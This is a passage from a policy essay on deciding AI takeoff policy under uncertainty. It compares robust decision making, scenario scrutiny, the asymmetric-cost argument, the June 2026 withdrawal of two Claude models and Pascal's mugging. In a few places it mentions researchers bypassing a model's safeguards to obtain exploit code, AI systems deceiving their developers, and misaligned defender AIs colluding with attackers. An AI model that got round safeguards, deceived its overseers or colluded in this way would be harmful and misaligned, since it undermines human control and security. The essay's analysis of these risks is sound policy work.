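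This is a useful way to sort a long list, and it made the raters consider futures they might have preferred to ignore. But a panel's ratings can't show how much an option would achieve. Raters could call cyber defence critical in some scenario whether it would prevent 1% of the damage or half of it, and that kind of difference separates the worked table from its strong-effect version. Seven colleagues are also likely to share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven strangers. CFG acknowledges that the scores are subjective and only indicative. Its summary and conclusion give different lists of the six most urgent options, with only four in common.

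The raters judged each option separately, not as a package, and the method does not capture how the options affect one another. Yet CFG warns governments against adopting only some of the options, because missing parts would undermine the whole.

The Takeoff scenario is also much more benign than the "fast" state in the worked table. It includes breakthroughs in science and medicine and dramatic improvements in living conditions, although people struggle to keep control of systems they no longer understand. An option could do well in that scenario and still help little in a disaster. Someone who expects a takeoff to go badly might even think it harmful to add computing power, which CFG wants Europe to do quickly.

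### Scenario scrutiny

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project recommends examining one future in much more detail. It challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each stage, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether any company or government is failing to act in its own interests for no good reason.

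One of its examples concerns laws that make AI developers pay for the harm they cause. In the story, an American company is using an AI system to do its research 50 times faster but isn't sure the system shares the company's goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the company continues, it may lose control of the system, and if it stops, it gives up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit does little to resolve this dilemma, though it might have prevented some risky product releases earlier.

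The method also changed the group's own plans. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the group realised that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. The group then added a crash programme to develop it. A panel rating an international pause from 1 to 3 could easily have missed this problem.

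The AI Futures Project regards a plausible success story as a minimum requirement for a policy proposal. It accepts that proposals should also work in other futures, and that a detailed story can make the future it describes seem more likely than it is. A group that expects a fast takeoff will tend to write about one. Narayanan and Kapoor could in turn ask supporters of restriction for a story in which AI develops slowly, licences leave a few companies in charge and the public is better off as a result.

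RDM and scenario scrutiny compensate for each other's weaknesses. Scrutinizing a scenario can reveal a missing step, such as the technology for verifying a treaty, that a model will omit if its builders haven't thought of it. Simulating thousands of futures can show whether the policy still works when the competitor is two years behind instead of two months.

### Computer models of AI policy

No full computational RDM study of takeoff policy seems to exist. The closest is a master's thesis about military AI, *Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), which simulates two imaginary nations that develop autonomous weapons. One is richer, more advanced and more ethically cautious. The other is poorer but growing faster.

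Wilmes simulated 5,000 futures of 30 years each and defined an arms race as a rise of more than 50% in a nation's defence spending within five years. About 40% of the futures contained one. Races were more common when both nations reacted quickly to each other's build-up. Wilmes also tested several strategies with 1,000 runs each. An agreed cap on how autonomous the weapons could be did little to prevent races, because the nations competed by building more weapons instead of better ones. The stronger nation did better by limiting its rival's access to money, components and researchers.

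The result about the cap is a useful warning, since a limit on the size of AI models might similarly encourage developers to run more of them. But the ranking of strategies depends on what counts as success. Wilmes chose strategies that reduced the number of races and helped the stronger nation win, and acknowledged taking a Western point of view. A neutral country might not care who won. Some of the futures are also hard to believe, since in two-thirds of the arms races at least one nation spent over 46% of its national income on defence. The search algorithm described only about a quarter of the races, so Wilmes compared averages to look for the causes of the rest.

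*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance, valuable mainly for revealing unintended consequences before a rule takes effect. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a forum post, argues for comparing strategies across several futures because neither experts nor forecasting methods can predict AI reliably. Other forum writers propose a shared model that could generate tens of thousands of futures, including events such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Think tanks could adapt the model and test their plans on it. Its proponents acknowledge that organisations relying on the same model could all make the same mistake.

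A harder problem is deciding whether to believe the model. Lempert and Robalino could reject any version of their model that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic history. There is no record of past takeoffs to test a model of AI policy against. Such a model could still show what follows from each camp's assumptions, but history would rule out fewer of them.

### What the two camps agree on

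One informal test of robustness is whether people who expect different futures support the same policy. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. The project grew out of a workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

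Both sides agree that misalignment remains an unsolved problem, and they want more research on it, along with safeguards that would work even if that research fails. They think current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also think developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should examine their models, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They want governments to hire people who can follow the technology. Both sides think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it too.

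Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles outside the laboratory to limit recursive self-improvement, but they agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. They have also said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

Some of this agreement is shallow. *AI 2027* treats alignment as essential because it expects other safeguards to fail against AI systems much more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as one useful measure among several. The list also leaves out licences, pauses and limits on open models, the policies the camps have argued about most.

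In RDM terms, the two sides have agreed on much of the monitoring that an adaptive policy would need. Audits, disclosure and expert officials would help a government notice signposts, and the participants are working together on measurements that could show which of their two futures is arriving. They have not agreed on how a government should respond to what it learns.

### Do probabilities come back unannounced?

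RDM's users have to choose which futures to test and how bad a result must be to count as failure. A critic can object that these choices influence which policy looks best, just as probabilities would, but that no one has to defend them.

In the worked example, the number of successes depends on how analysts divide the futures. With a limit of 10 points, Hedge passes in two of the three futures, Restriction in two and Resilience in one. If analysts split the slow future according to whether AI catches up with people before or after 2050, Hedge passes in three of the four futures and Restriction in two. If they split the strong-effect future instead, Restriction passes in three and Hedge in two. Counting successes treats every listed future as equally important, so it has the same flaw as assigning them equal probabilities.

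The limit matters just as much. If officials raise it from 10 to 60, Restriction passes in all three futures and Hedge fails in one. A limit of 10 rules out Restriction, which does best in both fast futures, because it exceeds the limit in the slow one, so the lower limit is not necessarily the more cautious choice.

Even the choice of which futures to test can determine the result. Lempert and Robalino assumed that new technology would never spread faster than the fastest rate in the historical record, which was reasonable for power stations. An analyst who placed a similar limit on AI progress would exclude a fast takeoff before testing any policy. The AI Futures Project would say that the analyst had assumed the answer, while Narayanan and Kapoor might regard the limit as a sensible use of history.

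In *The future of AI*, CFG says it chose its five scenarios to be plausible, diverse and thought-provoking. It doesn't present them as a representative sample, so doing well in four of the five doesn't mean that an option has an 80% chance of working.

The objection is strong against any method that reduces robustness to a score, but weaker if analysts report where each policy fails. Hedge fails when policy has a strong effect in a fast takeoff, no matter how many times analysts divide the futures. Each camp can check the ranges and ask for wider ones. Officials still have to judge how likely the conditions for failure are, but that is a much narrower question. In the earlier example with a 25% chance of a fast takeoff, they only had to decide whether a strong effect was more likely than not.

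### Too weak for the worst case?

A policy that is acceptable in every future may do too little in the most dangerous one. The measures in the *Asterisk* article are open to this criticism. If disclosure rules had been in force in the AI Futures Project's story about the two rival companies, the government would have known that the American company might lose control of its system. It would still have had to decide whether to shut the system down, with a competitor two months behind.

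The way analysts select robust policies can make this worse. CFG says its list favours robust, tractable measures over those that are politically difficult or useful only in particular scenarios. This kind of selection would tend to exclude an emergency power to halt AI training, because such a power could be vital in a takeoff but a nuisance in every other future.

Robust policies can still be strong. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, as the title indicates, allowing for disagreement among climate models led to faster emissions cuts. In the worked example, Restriction is the only policy that passes in every future once the limit is 60. Robustness leads to weak policies mainly when analysts require a policy to cost almost nothing in the mildest future.

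An adaptive policy can also include drastic measures without imposing them immediately. Sarma and colleagues argue that planning for difficult futures often produces tools that are useful in easier ones. For example, the technology for checking compliance with an AI treaty has to exist before a crisis, but it restricts nobody until governments sign the treaty.

The value of this revision depends on how reliable the warning is. Suppose the chance of a fast takeoff is 25% and policy would have a strong effect. In a fast takeoff, the revised Hedge scores −240 if the trigger works and −500, the same as the original Hedge, if it fails. The revised Hedge then has a higher expected value than immediate Restriction only if the trigger works more than about 58% of the time.

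A trigger could fail because a company hides its progress, officials argue about whether the threshold has been reached, or a government backs down when a rival is close behind. Lempert and Robalino did not examine whether later legislatures would follow an earlier one's plan. In a takeoff lasting a few months, there might be no time to adopt another plan.

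## The argument from unequal costs of error

If a takeoff could be over before officials agree on a plan, governments have some reason to act before they know whether one is coming. The usual case for acting early is that failing to prepare for a fast takeoff would be a much costlier mistake than preparing for one that never comes. Set out in steps, this asymmetric-cost argument runs as follows:

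1. A fast takeoff is a live possibility.
2. Being unprepared for one would be catastrophic and irreversible.
3. Safeguards would reduce the harm.
4. If takeoff is slow, the safeguards will have cost little, and society can recover what it lost.
5. Governments should therefore adopt the safeguards.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a decision rule. For someone maximising expected value, a "live possibility" must mean a probability above the break-even point. For Hedge, that point is 16.7% in the worked table and 1.6% in the strong-effect version. Under maximin, premise 4 is unnecessary, because any improvement in the worst case justifies a safeguard, however large the loss in a slow takeoff. Under the European Commission's precautionary principle, reasonable grounds for concern replace a probability, and premise 4 becomes a test of proportionality.

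Minimax regret fits the wording of the argument best, because it directly compares the sizes of the two mistakes. If Resilience and Hedge are the only options, their largest regrets are 40 and 8, so the rule picks Hedge. With two policies and two states, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected value with each state at 50%. Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 1% will therefore think this version of the argument is heavily biased towards caution.

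Under any decision rule, the loss from being unprepared is only the harm that preparation would have prevented. In the worked table, wrongly choosing Resilience over Restriction makes a fast takeoff 50 points worse, and wrongly choosing Restriction makes a slow one 60 points worse. The second error is therefore worse, whereas the argument assumes the first is. In the strong-effect version, the losses are 800 and 60 points respectively, so the argument holds.

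### The Covid-19 analogy

The AI Futures Project argues mainly that governments should take the danger seriously. Its main example is a 3 March 2020 column by the economist Tyler Cowen about two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" saw how fast the virus was spreading in Wuhan and extrapolated to a pandemic. "Base-raters" accepted the growth curves but thought the worst outcomes unlikely, since most of the world, most of the time, does not change quickly. Cowen noted that research on forecasting often favours base rates. He didn't know which side was right, but he was getting more worried.

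The AI Futures Project thinks that setting AI catastrophe aside as speculative repeats a mistake from early 2020, when some people said there was "no evidence" of a coming pandemic because the prediction still rested on assumptions. Yet the virus was dangerous, containment had already failed, and trade connected the whole world. The group thinks people should have acted on the best guess that a pandemic was coming instead of waiting for certainty that might come too late. More generally, it objects to the idea that people who are uncertain enough about a danger should act as if they were certain of being safe.

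The general point is correct, but great uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if disaster were certain either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems and research on the risks, so they aren't asking governments to act as if AI were safe.

The analogy is weaker as evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project picked an alarm that came true, though it also mentions one that didn't, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. It responds that it is only asking people to use the best tools they have, such as expert judgement and common sense. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) adds another case in which sceptics were wrong about a growth curve. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. But a few successes don't show how often such alarms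 are right. By March 2020 people could also watch the virus multiply, whereas the recent acceleration at Anthropic could be either compounding growth or a one-time gain.

The analogy is also little help in choosing safeguards. Two officials who agreed in March 2020 that a pandemic was coming could still disagree about whether to stockpile masks, close borders or shut schools.

### Preparation or restriction

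The AI Futures Project argues for starting early even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the most powerful systems are many decades away. It points to problems that grew because earlier generations put them off, including government debt and antibiotic resistance. It accepts that distant dangers deserve less effort because they are harder to foresee and prevent, but argues that they still deserve some. It therefore recommends "basic common-sense steps". Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals match its own, and it describes the pair as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

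Another of its examples supports caution about restriction too. The group wishes earlier governments had built more nuclear power, or at least not sabotaged what they had. Winter and Bullock blame regulation for making nuclear power uncompetitive, and estimate that the resulting air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths.

The AI Futures Project's version of the argument therefore supports preparation, which is close to Hedge. Where safety conflicts with other goals, the group says only that governments should weigh the choice knowing that AI could be the greatest challenge humanity has faced. Its support for stronger measures, such as an agreed slowdown, depends on its forecast that a takeoff is likely and close. Under the strong-effect payoffs, someone who puts the chance of a takeoff at 5% could accept the argument for Hedge and still reject Restriction, which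 does better than Hedge only above 14.8%.

### What extraordinary intervention costs

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) calls *AI as Normal Technology* one of the wisest things he has read about AI, then asks what happens if it is wrong. He writes that if AI systems start to improve themselves, they could strain the economy, the law and government, and the first country to have such systems might gain a lasting advantage.

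Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They quote Thompson as saying he can understand a plan that treats AI as abnormal and requires "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products". Because he later concludes that AI is abnormal, they take him to support such rules. They acknowledge that he is vague about the rules, so they had to fill in part of the position they argue against.

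Kapoor and Narayanan treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree, measured by the three criteria above: whether an intervention responds to harm that has not yet occurred, burdens people who did not cause it, and bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by executive order. An intervention is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative could address the risk. By this standard, they consider voluntary testing before release fairly ordinary and export controls on chips modest. A licensing system that let officials decide which models companies may release would need a much better defence. Premise 4 may thus hold for some safeguards but not others.

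Kapoor and Narayanan doubt restriction mainly because it relies on a single barrier, which makes it brittle. Nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because the core techniques are widely known and, they estimate, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If a breakthrough made models much cheaper to train, a government that had relied on scarcity would have little else to protect it.

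They conclude that if restriction can gain only a few months, the urgent priority is resilience. A three-month delay makes little difference to dangers that will last for decades, as in a slow takeoff, but it could last as long as the whole crisis if takeoff is over in months. Even so, a government that puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 10% should accept Restriction's 60-point loss relative to Resilience in a slow takeoff only if Restriction gains more than 540 points in a fast one. That is over half the damage in the worked table. Three months could prevent that much damage only if people used the time well, for instance to secure vulnerable systems or find out whether an AI system is deceiving its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that limiting access might help in the short run, and that early testing can give defenders time to prepare. On this view, restriction supports resilience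 by providing the time needed to build it.

The essay is mainly about misuse by hackers and terrorists. Its best precedent is software that searches for security flaws, which has outperformed people for years and is free to download. Defenders gained more from it than attackers because they had deeper access to their own systems. Adjusting to internet crime was rough, and 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, but society managed without restricting access to computers. The AI Futures Project objects that the balance between attack and defence is not reassuring if the AI systems on both sides are misaligned, because the defenders' systems might cooperate with the attackers'. The precedent is therefore much better evidence about a slow takeoff than a fast one.

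### Do restrictions escalate?

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect that, as knowledge spreads and costs fall, a government trying to keep powerful AI scarce would need increasingly strict limits, first on open models, then on online access to companies' models, and perhaps on the movement of researchers between countries. Each step would make premise 4 less plausible. If Restriction's slow payoff in the strong-effect version fell from 40 to 0, the probability at which it overtakes Hedge would rise from 14.8% to 23.5%.

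The history in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay is less one-sided than this prediction, and includes two cases in which officials overreached and then retreated. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill that would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but the courts and later administrations undid the restrictions. The essay's example of lasting growth is the FBI's surveillance apparatus, which expanded after terrorists began using dynamite.

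Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of intervention to say where they would stop, and expect the demands to keep growing if supporters can't. A supporter could meet the challenge by writing limits and an expiry date into the law.

Resilience is also hard to put into practice, as the essay acknowledges. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the American government is bad at all three. Restriction can take a single order from the executive. If a government can't deliver resilience, the realistic alternative to restriction may be very little protection. Kapoor and Narayanan think that governments that neglect resilience will end up imposing harsher and less effective restrictions. If they are right, being unprepared does harm even in a slow takeoff.

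### Liberty and public justification

Some harms of restriction are hard to put in a payoff table. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish policies that limit freedom, such as requiring licences to build certain models, from policies that do not, such as increasing funding for defences. They hold that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs reasonable people can reject. Only policies that limit freedom can violate this principle, and they see no clear way to quantify the harm of violating it.

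Narayanan and Kapoor think the fight over California's SB 1047 shows that people care about legitimacy. Some opponents of the bill were companies protecting their interests. But in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars and advocates of progress who joined them did so because they believed the government was exceeding its authority by acting on premises they did not share. This also affects premise 3, since a safeguard that much of the public considers illegitimate may not last long enough to help.

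If the principle is absolute, officials must rule out Restriction before comparing payoffs, however likely a fast takeoff is. The three criteria in the later essay are milder and work more like a safety margin. Under the strong-effect payoffs, an official who required double the usual break-even probability before limiting freedom would choose Restriction over Hedge at about 30% instead of 14.8%.

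According to the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply the standard consistently. They want governments to act against AI-driven discrimination and erosion of social trust, though reasonable people dispute these dangers and nobody has a precise model of them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that many of their remedies, such as public funding for journalism, restrict nobody. That is a fair defence of those remedies, but the principle has a deeper problem, because reasonable people can also reject the belief that a company's next model is safe. If they are right and the company goes ahead, they bear a risk that nobody has justified to them.

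### Who gains power

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restriction concentrates power in a few companies. The AI Futures Project says it need not, and regards a ban on open models that leaves companies alone as a straw man. It expects companies' own models to become dangerous long before open ones, so regulators can focus on the companies. Most attempts at AI safety regulation have also tried to exempt open-source projects. The AI Futures Project also favours treaties, such as an agreement between the United States and China to slow down. Limits on the leading developers would make them less dominant and less dangerous, and would improve the relative position of open models.

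This is a good reply to the claim that restriction always favours large companies, but the exemption might not last. If open models are only a few months behind, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe, they would soon reach whatever level made the companies' models dangerous. Regulators would then have to extend the limits or abandon them. A treaty would also shift power towards the governments that enforce it, which could make the abuse of central control described in the section on maximin more likely.

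The two sides also disagree about whether a government can respond better to surprises if AI is widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can, because central control creates a single point of failure. The AI Futures Project asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The answer depends on the surprise, since central control helps a government stop something quickly, while wide availability helps many people repair damage or defend themselves.

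### Can a government undo its mistakes?

Extinction is permanent, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The argument assumes that a government can, by contrast, easily lift a restriction it turns out not to need. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect and that the process can be slow and expensive. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, writes that nuclear policy erred in both directions. Governments took 18 years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and they made nuclear energy almost impossible to build for a generation.

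Suppose a government adopts Restriction and learns within a year that takeoff is slow. If it then repeals the limits, it loses 10 points compared with Resilience, instead of the 60 it would lose by keeping them. This smaller loss lowers the probability of a fast takeoff above which Restriction beats Resilience on expected value.

| If takeoff is slow | Average loss | Break-even, worked table | Break-even, strong effect |
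|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The government always repeals | 10 | 16.7% | 1.2% |
| It repeals half the time | 35 | 41.2% | 4.2% |
| It never repeals | 60 | 54.5% | 7.0% |

An official who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 5% and expects a strong effect should prefer Restriction to Resilience if repeal is at least 50% likely, but not if the limits will be permanent. Hedge may still be better than both. Repeal can't restore everything, because some companies will have closed by then.

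### The withdrawal of two Claude models

In June 2026 the US government provided a rare test of how such a restriction works. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

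According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

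The order met all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria. It responded to a possible attack, and its burden fell on the developer and its ordinary users. It also came in a confidential letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls its legal basis novel and uncertain. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to all foreigners. It is also doubtful that letting someone send questions to a model counts as exporting it.

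The case supports premise 4 in a narrow sense. The government acted three days after the release and reversed itself 18 days later, which shows that a restriction on AI can be temporary. Nobody has measured how much harm the restriction did in that time. Kahn suggests that the order could deter investors, and quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who expected it to persuade many Chinese-born researchers to leave American laboratories.

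But lifting the order didn't restore the earlier situation. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a broad launch in July. An executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, and in August the administration finalised a "voluntary framework" for such models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly refuse to take part after what happened to Anthropic. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had nevertheless seen the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out.

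Kapoor and Narayanan had warned of this kind of escalation in May, before the order, but their warning is only one successful prediction, and the circumstances were unusual. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that hostility to the company was the real motive. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the treatment of OpenAI as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case. Both could be right if officials turned a measure against one company into a general practice. The episode shows that escalation can happen within weeks, but not how often it would happen under a less hostile administration or a clearer law.

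It also provides almost no evidence about premise 3. The order kept finished models from customers but did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones. The AI Futures Project expects a takeoff to happen inside AI companies, as they use their latest systems for research. An order like this would slow that research mainly by cutting off foreign employees' access to those systems.

Anthropic and the Center for American Progress want Congress to create a proper power to block or restrict dangerous models. The Center's version would be temporary, and officials would have to publicly disclose any use of it, which courts could review. Such a law would at least remove the objection that officials had bypassed normal government, and it would make repeal more likely.

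### Keeping options open

A government that expects to learn more has a reason to avoid choices it can't take back. Economists call the benefit of keeping choices open "option value". Watney wants institutions that keep mistakes "fixable, not permanent", and compares preparing for a takeoff to buying a fire extinguisher for a house you don't expect to burn down. He would start by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, proper funding of about $84 million a year. The comparison suits such measures because an extinguisher is cheap and restricts nobody. Accepting it doesn't commit anyone to restrictions on AI, just as owning an extinguisher doesn't commit anyone to banning gas cookers, even though a ban would prevent some fires.

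*Radical Optionality* develops the idea into a strategy. Winter and Bullock assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that its military uses will make some government oversight necessary. They also assume that competent institutions take years to build. They therefore conclude that governments should avoid over-regulating now while rapidly building their capacity to regulate later.

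Most of their measures are process rules like those discussed under the precautionary principle, and the burden can be very small. Under a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed and later abandoned, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock also favour if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, and definitions that an agency can update. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. Watney gives a technical example of rules becoming outdated. Two or three years ago, safety researchers generally wanted to include their own research in training data. Many now want to keep it out because it can teach models to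 evade safeguards. A law requiring the earlier practice would now be an obstacle.

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of some improvement in so important a transition would justify the cost a thousand times over. This expected-value argument leaves out the size of the improvement. A 5% chance of a negligible benefit is worth almost nothing, however important the transition. In Jones's model of safety spending, the best budget falls to zero when money does too little to reduce the risk. Their argument is much stronger for cheap measures, but those can be justified without it.

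They reject the strict precautionary principle partly because new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. Cowen calls this base-rate thinking, and the AI Futures Project would object to relying on it here. But the two groups could still agree on audits and reports without first settling their disagreement about takeoff.

A government that waits before limiting open models can still adopt a better rule later, but it loses the chance to contain any dangerous model released in the meantime. Restricting them at once keeps that chance, but may create an agency and a group of protected companies that resist repeal. Option value favours risking whichever mistake is easier to reverse, and for open models that depends on how dangerous the next release is.

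The other difficulty is time. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may not be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. If institutions take years to build and a takeoff begins in 2027, governments will have to make decisions with roughly the institutions they have now.

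## Whether the argument is a Pascal's mugging

A government that acts before it knows whether a takeoff is coming relies on high stakes to make up for a low probability. Winter and Bullock's argument for almost unlimited spending on preparation also relies on high stakes. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager or to Pascal's mugging, a newer puzzle in which someone multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous payoff and arrives at an absurd choice.

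### The wager and the mugging

In the 17th century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is in our interest. Believers give up little, and if God exists they gain eternal bliss, which has infinite value. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinity, so the argument works however unlikely God's existence seems.

The infinite payoff also ruins the argument. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek. Someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a hamburger might still end up believing in God, so going out for the hamburger has infinite expected value too. A jealous rival god might also punish Pascal's believers forever, which gives belief an infinite expected loss. Expected value then can't rank any action above any other.

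*Pascal's Mugging* (2007), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, replaces the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill a vast number of people. Writing out the number would take far more material than the known universe contains, but a few symbols can define it. A common version of Occam's razor treats hypotheses as more probable when they are simpler to describe. Adding one symbol makes the threat vastly worse but only slightly more complicated, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

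The usual reply to Pascal's wager, that the possible gains and losses cancel out, fails for Pascal's mugging because the stakes are finite. Infinite gains and losses are easy to cancel because they are all the same size, but finite ones cancel only if their probabilities match exactly. Yudkowsky worried that an AI system built to follow expected-value calculations would let the slightest mismatch outweigh every other consideration, and he had no satisfactory solution.

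*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of repayment at one in 1,000 and refuses. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal thinks repayment is much less likely because he doubts the man has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal gives one chance in 10 quadrillion that the powers are real and the mugger will use them to keep any promise, however large. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days for it. The expected gain is about 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

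Pascal's mistake may be to settle on the probability that the mugger will keep his promise before hearing how large the promise is. If that probability fell in proportion to the size of the promise, the mugger could not persuade him by promising more.

### Multiplying the stakes

The same thing can happen in the worked table. Suppose we multiply every payoff in the fast column by *k* and leave the slow column alone. Moving from Resilience to Hedge still loses 8 points if takeoff is slow, but it now gains 40*k* points if takeoff is fast. Hedge therefore has the higher expected value once the probability of a fast takeoff exceeds

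8/(8 + 40*k*).

We can do the same for the global halt from the discussion of minimax regret, which scores −100 if takeoff is slow and −850 if it is fast. The halt beats the other three policies once the probability exceeds 192/(192 + 110*k*).

| *k* | Hedge beats Resilience above | Global halt beats all the others above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16.7% | 63.6% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 14.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.17% |
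| 1,000,000 | 0.00002% | 0.00017% |

When *k* is a million, a government should prefer Hedge to Resilience even if the chance of a fast takeoff is just above 2 in 10 million. Hedge prevents 4% of the damage whatever the value of *k*. If that means a 4% chance of averting the disaster, the government gives up 8 points for about an 8 in a billion chance of averting it.

Nobody can say what *k* should be. In the original table, a disastrous fast takeoff is only ten times as bad as a slow one is good. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live if humanity survives could defend a far higher ratio.

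### Two charges against AI policy

Narayanan and Kapoor make two complaints about this reasoning in their 2024 article for AI as Normal Technology, under a heading that warns of Pascal's wager. One is that people who give extinction an unfathomably large negative value will act on any probability of it, however small. They would have to conclude that "x-risk [existential risk] should be everyone's top priority all the time". Applied to AI, the complaint is that the probability of extinction is too small to act on.

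The other complaint is that **the reasoning would justify any restriction**. An AI catastrophe could kill billions, even without counting future people. Narayanan and Kapoor say the expected harm from a 1% risk would then be so high that governments should spend vastly more on safety and "consider draconian measures such as stopping AI development".

Narayanan and Kapoor object to acting on the 1% probability because they think no sound method produced it. This second complaint is not about a Pascal's mugging in the strict sense, which involves far smaller probabilities, such as one in 10 quadrillion.

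### Is the probability too small?

People routinely guard against dangers of around one in a million, and hardly anyone considers these precautions Pascal's muggings. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still carry more than one engine, and pilots practise for engine failure. Astronomers look for dangerous asteroids even though the chance of a planet-killing impact in any century is between about one in a million and one in 10 million.

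Most published estimates of AI risk are far higher than one in a million. Even the sceptics' estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, 0.1%, is a thousand times higher. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist at about a thousandth of Lina Khan's 15%, which is still about 150 times one in a million.

People who work in AI safety don't usually justify their work with tiny probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, reports that they gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50% when asked about the chance of human extinction in the next decade. These answers are weak evidence about the risk itself because, as the post acknowledges, people who look into the danger and find it unconvincing tend to take other jobs. The post's own tentative estimate is 1%, roughly the share of people who have red hair.

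Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that all these numbers are guesses. That is a good reason to distrust an estimate of 10%, but it doesn't make the risk Pascalian. To put the risk below one in a million, someone must be more than 99.9999% sure that no such catastrophe will happen, and that much confidence also needs evidence.

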